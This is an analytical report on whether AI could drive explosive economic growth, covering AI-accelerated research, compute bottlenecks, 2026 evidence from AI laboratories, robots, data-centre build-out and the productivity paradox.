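The boost to growth from faster research also fades as ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort becomes 2.25 times as productive and stays that way, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, values that fit the US economy as a whole. Technology that had been improving by 1% a year improves by 2.25% at first, but the rate gradually returns to 1%. In the end, technology is 31% better than it would have been, and about three quarters of that gain arrives within forty years. The higher growth rate would last only if AI kept making research more productive.

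### What mathematical proofs are worth

Mathematics needs almost nothing but thought, and AI made major progress in it in 2026. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI then released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had failed to solve the first two problems for decades and the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so this progress fits the bottom row of the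 table well.

The proofs are likely to add very little to output in the next few years. Engineers have long computed how air flows over a wing without knowing whether the equations can break down in extreme cases. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true. The Unique Games Conjecture mainly shows that certain better methods probably don't exist, which can save people from looking for them.

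A faster algorithm has a more direct use. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, is used in a lot of software for sound, images and communications. The standard method needs about n log n steps for n data points. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) OpenAI's proof that about n√(log n) steps are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method of that kind can do better. For a million data points, that could mean about 4.5 times fewer steps, but there could also be no practical saving, because such formulas ignore constant factors, which can be large. If the full saving were available, Fourier transforms took up 1% of all computing, and computing were 3% of the economy, the new method would save about 0.02% of output.

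Mathematics can become much more valuable when somebody combines it with something physical. Bazzichi and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first pictures were blurred by a flaw in its mirror. Astronomers sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. The algorithms were useful because telescopes and medical scanners existed to use them with. A large body of new mathematics may contain many such ideas, but somebody has to recognize them and build the equipment, and nobody can predict which proofs will matter.

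This depends on people or AI systems understanding the new results well enough to use them elsewhere. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. If they are right, counting solved problems exaggerates how much mathematics has gained, and probably how much the economy will gain.

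### Does AI research need more computers?

AI research happens entirely on computers, but it still needs experiments. Researchers train a model with a new idea built in and see whether it does better than a model without it. Each experiment takes computing power, and people disagree about whether a shortage of it would stop millions of AIs doing this research from making much faster progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute replace each other, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and the companies' use of it per researcher rose by a larger proportion than its relative price fell, which gives a σ of about 2.6. At that value, extra thinking, such as designing better experiments,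 can easily make up for a shortage of compute.

But AI models also grew enormously over the same years. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest current size, their progress depends on how many tests of that size a company can afford, and the cost of each test rose faster than pay. With this adjustment, Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

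Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations, and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of the compute each company used to train its main models, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This in effect treats the number of large experiments as constant, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of the compute for research and development went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect the results if it had stayed the same every year, but since sources disagree this much about 2024, there is little reason to trust an assumption about the ten years before it.

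One way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, the same compute allows a thousand times as many tests. Judging which small results will hold at a larger scale is thinking, and AI could become better at it than people. More efficient training methods don't help in the same way, as Whitfill and Wu point out. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also increase what the company can do with its largest training run, so the experiments have to match a more advanced model.

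Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model and considers only whether AI takes over new research tasks, and becomes cheaper to run, fast enough for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over tasks from time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On software and research tasks compiled by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of long and short tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people. At that pace, the human share would shrink by 92% a year.

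AI's running costs are the greater uncertainty. Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance differ by a factor of ten. None of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest fifth of these rates produces an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth do. Overall, 49% of the simulations produce one, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, since it depends on which range of published estimates one chooses to simulate.

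Cunningham and colleagues estimate more directly how much AI improvements, whatever their cause, raise research productivity. They find that doubling the efficiency of AI training currently makes AI research about 1.5 times as productive. Each doubling has so far taken about twice as much research effort as the last, so for progress to accelerate without more compute or people, each doubling would have to make research twice as productive. In their own units, a one-point improvement on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by about 9%, and the threshold is 15%. They think the effect has been getting stronger.

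This conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. With tenfold progress and everything else the same, research would have to become only about 1.4 times as productive with each doubling of efficiency, and AI would already be past the threshold. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means research effort is now growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

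The 9% is also uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic put the figure at about 4 times for its staff using Claude Mythos Preview. People may misjudge how much time they save, and saving time on coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount if researchers have to wait for experiments.

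Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose a training run has two steps that each take half of the compute. If AI is very good at improving one step and can't improve the other, it can cut the total compute by at most half. The same happens when a method is close to its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can more than double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect bursts like this, with the largest gains in parts of AI research where a computer can easily check the results.

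### The evidence from 2026

The most independent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate measures results, so it is more convincing than a survey of how productive people feel. But it covers only tasks with clear instructions and success criteria, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

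In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often AI agents completed research tasks from its staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Even if a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents did 46% of the work instantly, the researcher could get through at most 1.9 times as much. Checking the agents' work would reduce that. Staff presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of tasks. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

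The trend is fast, but perhaps slower than Tadepalli's estimate implies. The share of these tasks that agents failed to complete fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a rate of about 46% a year, while the human share in Tadepalli's calculation falls 92% a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers tasks of a fixed length and the second covers all research work. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that progress on METR's task set carries over fully to work inside a laboratory.

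Progress in predicting text has accelerated much more. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's published figures to calculate that the error of OpenAI's base models on unseen text had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. The text was OpenAI's own code, so this too is a narrow test. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI's help rather than from more compute or better ideas from people.

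Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. These results are what one would expect if writing code was never the main constraint. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile without the company's data.

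Together, these reports make it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research at some companies, on some measures by a lot. They don't yet show that progress could sustain itself if the supply of compute stopped growing. The companies were adding compute throughout, so a twofold speed-up is compatible with progress either sustaining itself or stalling without that growth.

### From faster AI to a faster economy

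Faster progress in AI may not speed up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Training methods could improve at an accelerating rate because a computer can test them in minutes, while AI's ability to manage a building site improves slowly for lack of data. They expect progress in AI research to carry over to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and perhaps eventually to harder-to-check work.

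Benjamin Jones adds that weak links limit growth twice, once within each field of research and again when the economy combines the results. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year in every industry, until AI raises that to 10% in industries that make up half of all spending. Overall growth first rises to 5.5%. But if σ between the two halves is 0.5, the Baumol effect pulls it down to 4.5% after ten years and 2.9% after thirty, even though research still raises productivity in the fast half by 10% a year.

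Even 2.9% would be a remarkable rate for productivity growth. Jones notes that accelerations much smaller than those in the explosive-growth scenarios would still matter enormously over time. Over 150 years, living standards rise about fifteenfold at 1.8% annual growth and almost fiftyfold at 2.6%. AI could make that difference without ever making research ten times faster, if it kept making research more productive as ideas got harder to find.

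Faster AI research would do much more for growth if it led to machines that could carry out experiments as well as plan them. A laboratory might spend 20% of its budget on thinking, 40% on manual work, and 40% on materials and everything else. With σ at one half, its research would be about 1.6 times as fast if thinking became free. If robots also did the manual work for free, it would be more than six times as fast.

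## How fast can machines, power and robots be built?

Suppose a furniture factory runs its machines for 40 hours a week, and AI gives it perfect designs, schedules and accounts for free. The factory would waste less wood and its machines would sit idle less often, so it might make 20% more furniture. To make much more than that, it could run the machines at night, which would take more workers or robots. A week has 168 hours, so the machines could run at most 4.2 times as long as they do now. The factory could also buy more machines, but someone would have to build them first.

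An entire economy faces the same limit. If all manual and mental work suddenly became free and unlimited, the economy would still have only its existing buildings, machines and power stations. Capital earns about a third of income, so under the formula for infinite automation, output would be 1.6 times as large if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.3, and three times as large if it is 0.5. Further growth would require more or better capital.

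The table shows yearly growth at different rates of investment and return in the Y = AK model, in which machines can do every task. In each case, 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Share of output invested | Each dollar of capital produces $0.35 a year | $0.70 a year | $1.40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| 40% | 9% | 23% | 51% |
| 75% | 21% | 48% | 100% |

The $0.35 column is close to the US economy today. At that level, investing three quarters of all output would still not raise growth to 30% a year, which is why proponents of explosive growth count on cheap robots.

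### Why manual work may come last

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox, that machines are often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. The usual explanation is that sight, balance and touch evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice the enormous amount of processing they involve. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it. Training data add to the imbalance today, because the internet holds vast amounts of text but few recordings of what a hand feels and does as it works.

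The paradox implies that AI will automate mental work first and much manual work later. It also complicates the comparison with mechanization, because engines took over force and speed but left people the parts of physical work that need eyes and hands. Most of the work left to electricians and carers is of this kind, and automating it depends on a kind of thinking.

It is very uncertain how long the automation of physical work will lag behind that of mental work. Bara roughly estimates that a language model that reasons needs 10^11 to 10^13 computing operations a second, and that a robot that handles objects or finds its way around needs 10^15 to 10^18. The robot could therefore need anywhere from 100 to 10 million times as much computing. Bara's estimate of an 81-year delay uses the top of that range. At the bottom, the delay would be 23 years if computing grew by 22% a year, and less than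 seven if it doubled every year.

Erdil and Besiroglu's best guess was that the whole human brain, which handles both mental and physical work, performs 10^15 operations a second. If that is right, a shortage of computing power is probably not the main obstacle to better robots. Engineers still lack the methods and data to match the brain with that much power.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that the lag will be short. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and later built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. These machines could do skilled work when a person controlled them, so robots lack a skilled controller. Binder thinks an AI that could do every job people do remotely, including mechanical engineering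 and animation, would have the skills to control them.

The evidence from remote-controlled machines is strong for the tasks it covers, but people used these machines mainly where nobody could safely or easily be present, so the machines did not have to be as fast or cheap as a worker on the spot. An AI's ability to do remote jobs is weaker evidence that it could control robots, because designing a hinge or animating a hand does not require reacting within a fraction of a second, as handling a slipping plate does.

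### Robots in 2026

General-purpose robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, according to Binder. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but programmers had to specify every motion. Robots that can handle a crumpled shirt have partly overcome that limitation.

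Binder gives no speeds or failure rates for these tasks, though a robot's value depends largely on them. Like Narayanan's software agents, a robot that fails unpredictably needs a supervisor. An outside evaluator could test robots better than a demonstration does by putting them to work in unfamiliar homes and factories for several weeks and counting how often people had to step in. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", though it said they were improving rapidly. It also mentioned a surgical robot that can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, but a person controls that robot, and the source is a paid advertisement from its manufacturer.

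Humanoid robot prices are falling into the range of car prices. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, though it can't replace most workers. Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-size one for $20,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the price of the best humanoids at about $100,000 in 2025. They estimated production at perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year, compared with roughly 100 million cars.

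They expect robots to get cheaper as solar panels have, whose price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number ever made. If robots did the same, the price of a $100,000 robot would fall by 97.5%, to $2,500, by the time factories made a billion a year. But if production doubled every year from 10,000, it would take about 17 years to reach a billion.

Robots could pay for themselves long before that. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. If it worked at half a person's speed for 40 hours a week, it would need 50 weeks, not counting electricity and repairs. Few investments pay back that quickly, so a robot could still be worth buying if it were much slower or worked far fewer hours. But it must do the whole job, because a firm that still has to pay somebody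 to stand by saves very little.

### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industrial growth to start gradually, with AI designing robots and managing the people who build them. Many people could move into this work. Korinek and colleagues class 62% of US employment as cognitive. If AI did all of that work and everyone displaced moved into the remaining jobs, those jobs would have 2.6 times as many workers. That is less than one and a half doublings, even assuming everyone could do their new job competently. For growth to continue, robots would have to do the mining, building and assembly themselves, including making more robots.

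MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the second stage with automated factories. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, excluding time spent on permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

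The result here depends mostly on the assumption that a group of factories can reproduce itself in two years. Tesla built a factory in ten months, but its suppliers had the steel, machine tools and electronics ready, so that figure leaves out the time one factory's worth of industry would need to produce them.

Binder addresses this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder takes the 2017 tables for 402 US industries, replaces the workers with robots and chips, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together without any running short of supplies. If the economy reinvested everything it produced, its physical output would double roughly every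 year. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change this, because they are a small part of total output.

| What doubles | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated factories (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Three quarters of them build new factories | 2.5 years |
| Robots (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Each earns over $200,000 a year, and owners spend it all on more robots | Under 6 months |
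| Automated industry (Binder) | All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Automated industry (Binder) | All output reinvested, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Automated industry (Binder) | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Electricity generation (Binder) | Build-out starting from today's economy | 4 years, then 2 more |

A one-year doubling is much faster than the $0.35 column of the first table allows, even with everything reinvested. This is presumably partly because much of today's capital is houses, shops and offices, which an economy devoted to making machines could leave out. Its output would also be an unusual mix of factories, metals and energy. Binder doesn't convert this growth into GDP, because the goods that robots mass-produce would become very cheap. The physical economy could therefore double in a year while GDP grew by much less.

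The last row matters most for the next few decades because it starts from the existing economy. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, even if AI could already do all human work. Electricity would be one of the slower parts because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, which is extraordinary but not yet explosive. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Starting from 10,000, reaching even 10 million in four years would mean doubling about every five months.

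MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that growth could eventually be faster still, because living things copy themselves so quickly. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, duckweed in two days, and one species of bacterium in under ten minutes. Flies are the closest comparison because they have brains, digestion and limbs, and they show that it is physically possible for a complicated machine to reproduce in days. But a fly builds itself at room temperature from food that already contains most of the chemicals it needs, while a robot needs refined metals and chips from some of the most complex factories in the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't predict that industry will match the flies.

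### Mines and permits

Long construction times don't by themselves prevent fast growth, because companies can build many things at once, but they make it much more expensive. Suppose a mine takes three years to build. If demand for metal grows by 3% a year, about nine mines must be under construction for every hundred in operation. If demand doubles every year, the number under construction rises to 700. All 700 tie up machinery and produce nothing until they open, and their owners have to bet that demand will be eight times as high in three years. Exploration and permits can add many more years.

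Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. This is right if spending more produces more metal. Even if mining cost ten times as much, it would take about a tenth of output, leaving nine tenths for growth. But a weak link also typically has a low cost share before it becomes scarce, and spending more on a mine due to open in three years won't produce copper this year.

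Minerals are a more distant limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that increasing the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper. Known and estimated resources come to 6.6 billion tons, enough, on their figures, for about a 33-fold increase, or five doublings. They think better mining could extract copper from poorer rock and better technology would use less copper. Binder expects cheap oil to run out first, after the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from one year to nearly two.

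Governments set the rules for permits and can change them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if one country waived its permit requirements and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry, so others would feel strong pressure to follow. Their argument is persuasive if growth is already very fast. Before then, a government has to upset voters who live near a proposed power line in return for gains that nobody has seen yet.

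### The data-centre boom

AI data centres are a current test of how fast people can build, because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build them as fast as they can. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, tracks the largest ones by satellite. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capacity of specialized AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in less than a year. That is as fast as Binder's automated economy grows, even though people built the data centres.

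AI data centres could grow this quickly because they were a small part of the economy and could draw chips, transformers and electricians away from everybody else. Electricity use by all data centres grew by 17% in 2025. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that it will reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as reported in Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is growth of about 16% a year from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Binder has the electricity supply of a whole economy growing faster than that. The IEA doesn't assume, as Binder does, that AI can replace all workers, but data centres use only a few per cent of the world's electricity and can outbid most other customers.

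The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital in 2025, and the IEA expected 75% more in 2026. Yet the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) kept its main forecast for 2030 close to the one from a year earlier, because of bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027.

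Many of the planned projects may never be built. In some of the main growth markets, they would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the November outlook. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about the same as the United Kingdom's peak demand.

Some developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. But they have to wait for turbines, and to supply a data centre reliably they must build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of these projects in the United States.

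In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that US investment in data centres has climbed sharply during the AI boom. Prices of data-centre inputs, such as memory chips, have risen enough to raise overall inflation.

金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives more of its figures. Companies announced over $1 trillion of new data-centre investment in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's middle scenario, actual investment reaches a yearly rate of more than $880 billion, or over 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027. About half the spending goes on imports. The wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five. Consumer prices for a group of goods that includes computers and video equipment rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about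 3% a year for three years.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues requires extra investment of more than half of GDP a year, over twenty times what the Federal Reserve economists expect for data centres. If spending 2% of GDP already causes shortages, a boom of that size would cause far more. However, data-centre spending is unusually concentrated on a few products, and a broader boom would spread its demand over more industries.

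Rising prices also mean that spending overstates how much companies are building. Goldman Sachs estimates cited in 杨's *AI加剧美国通胀？* show that some memory prices have risen more than tenfold since early 2025. Suppose memory made up 10% of a server's cost and its price rose tenfold while other costs stayed the same. The server would cost 1.9 times as much, so a company that doubled its spending would get only about 5% more servers.

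### What money and better design can do

Buyers wait five years for a turbine because orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers had too little capacity to keep up, not because a turbine takes that long to make. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which would shorten the wait. But they will build them only if they expect demand to last, since a factory built for a boom that ends in 2029 could lose its owners a lot of money. The IEA thinks this kind of investment could raise data centres' electricity use above its forecasts after 2030, which would be too late for the explosive growth some people expect this decade.

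Binder has a good reply to the fear that demand will collapse. If robots paid for themselves within months, investors wouldn't need to guess demand ten years ahead, and a lot of outside money would come in. In the short run, though, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Roughly the same has happened with data centres. The boom might even draw more people into factory jobs before robots took over those jobs.

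Better design can sometimes replace physical capital, and the power grid is a promising candidate. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. For example, a data centre could connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is busy. AI could help plan and run such a grid, but regulators and grid companies would have to agree.

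In other industries, the documented savings are smaller. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. More capable AI might save much more, since this estimate includes only what people already know how to do.

The largest efficiency gains so far are in AI itself, where the energy used for a given task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year. Electricity use by AI data centres still rose by 50% in 2025, because people used AI more and gave it harder tasks, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The efficiency gains are good for economic growth because the same power station can support far more AI work than it could a year earlier. They help less with the supply of turbines, copper and houses, because the amount of material each one needs has not fallen comparably.

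## What the productivity figures show

Companies are spending heavily on AI, but so far it has had little visible effect on output per hour of work. The same thing happened with computers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this gap the productivity paradox, and Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution* that people already apply the term to AI.

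The paradox seemed to go away for a while, as US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, even as machine learning advanced rapidly. Whether small gains count against the muscle-to-mind argument depends on what causes them.

### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, consider four explanations for the paradox. One is that the hopes for AI are false, as some earlier hopes for technology were. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that the problem of creating AI would be mostly solved within a generation.

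The statistics may also miss real gains, or one person's gain may be largely another's loss. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting advertisements and trading shares, where much of the profit comes at a competitor's expense. Job applications may now work the same way. If every applicant uses a chatbot to write a better letter, nobody's chances improve.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour delay as the explanation. A new technology has to become common before it can affect national totals, and firms have to change how they work. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. Online shopping was 0.2% of US retail sales in 1999, when many people already expected it to transform the industry, and took about two decades to approach 10%.

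Slow productivity growth in the past is also a poor predictor of future growth. In US data since 1948, growth in output per hour over one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in growth over the next. This evidence is weaker than 50 observations would suggest, because they are overlapping ten-year periods from less than 70 years of data. A few years of fast growth would likewise be little help in predicting the following decade.

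### How factories took up the electric motor

The standard example of delay is the electric motor, which took decades to raise productivity in American factories. The example comes from *The dynamo and the computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared the motor with the computer.

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

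At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and building. This could make power cheaper, but the work went on as before. Some owners then installed several smaller motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor, which was called unit drive.

Unit drive removed the need for shafts. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work, which made effective assembly lines possible. They could also stop one machine without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But an owner whose building and steam engine still worked had little reason to replace both at once. At least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began.

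TFP growth in US manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% a year in 1919–1929, according to Crafts (2001) in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*. Crafts cites a comparison of industries by David and Gavin Wright, which implies that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year in the 1920s, or half of the acceleration.

A company that uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings is like a factory with one large motor turning the old shafts. The larger gain might come from needing fewer reports. Companies may be able to redesign office work faster than factory owners could replace buildings, but we can't tell from the factory example how much faster.

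### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganization also affects the figures while it is going on. GDP counts a company's purchase of a server as investment. The months its staff spend preparing data, learning new software and redesigning procedures are also an investment, but GDP leaves out most of what this work creates. The staff's hours still count as labour, so measured productivity falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

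Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each making one unit of goods a year. Some of them stop making goods for a while to reorganize work around AI. Each year that one worker spends reorganizing creates an asset worth one unit, which adds 0.2 units to the output of goods in every later year.

| Year | Workers reorganizing | Measured output | Output including new assets | Measured growth | True growth |
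|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 96 | 100 | −4.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 92.8 | 100.8 | −3.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 94.4 | 102.4 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 104 | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 104.8 | 104.8 | 4.8% | 0.8% |

The economy appears to shrink for two years and then to boom, while true growth never exceeds 1.6%. Much of the apparent boom comes from people going back to making goods. By the fifth year the two measures agree, so the J-curve changes when a gain appears in the figures but not its final size. The error is also small in the third year, when reorganizing is high but steady, because unmeasured investment reduces measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output.

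The J-curve can explain only a limited shortfall in measured productivity growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that spending on driverless cars from 2014 to 2017, which totaled about 0.44% of one year's GDP, lowered measured productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. To lower it by one percentage point every year for five years, unmeasured investment would have to rise from nothing to 5% of output. That is equivalent to every worker in the country spending two hours of a 40-hour week on reorganization.

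For earlier technology, the amounts missing from the official figures were substantial. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) adjusted US TFP for unmeasured investment linked to research, software and computers. Adjusted TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official growth over that period was about 0.3 percentage points a year too low. But growth in output per hour had slowed by 1.5 points, so this undercount can explain only a small part of the slowdown. They found that AI's effect on the figures was small but growing.

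Some evidence points to the same pattern inside firms that use AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that most early industrial users had production disruptions at first and improvements later.

### Free and cheaper goods

GDP counts what people pay for, so it measures free products poorly. Suppose someone who used to pay a translator $200 now gets an equally good translation from a free chatbot and spends the $200 on a hotel. They now have both the translation and the hotel stay for the same total spending. Statisticians would record lower prices and higher real output if they treated the chatbot as a price cut in translation, but they would miss the gain if they left the chatbot out because nobody pays for it.

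Statistics can miss price cuts in paid services too. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm halves its price for a contract and writes twice as many, its revenue stays the same, and so does its measured output unless the price index captures the cut.

Some benefits have no price. More than 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote. Driverless cars that prevented most of those deaths would be a huge benefit, but GDP would capture little of it, and fewer crashes would mean less paid repair work, which GDP does count.

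The choice of statistical method has made a large difference to measured computer prices. US statisticians adjusted for improvements in quality, while British statisticians used traditional methods. Crafts reports that computer prices fell faster in the US figures than in the British ones, by 7.3 percentage points a year in 1979–89 and 8.8 in 1989–94. Yet the American method added only a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's estimated contribution to US growth, because computers were a small part of the economy.

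Several studies using different methods found that mismeasurement was not the main reason for the productivity slowdown after 2004. GDP had always missed some benefits of new products, so to explain the slowdown, the missing part would have had to grow much faster than before. AI could cause such growth, for instance by giving people free tutoring and medical advice. This would support the view that AI greatly improves people's lives, but not forecasts of 30% growth in measured output.

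### Computing paid off quickly

Crafts doubts there was much of a paradox to explain. Computing added 0.7 percentage points a year to US growth between 1974 and 1990, the period in which Solow made his remark. That was around 30% of all growth in output per person. The contribution rose to 1.9 points a year in 1996–2000. Electricity added about 0.6 points a year from 1899 to 1929, and would have added less without the factory redesigns of the 1920s. Steam took even longer to contribute much to growth.

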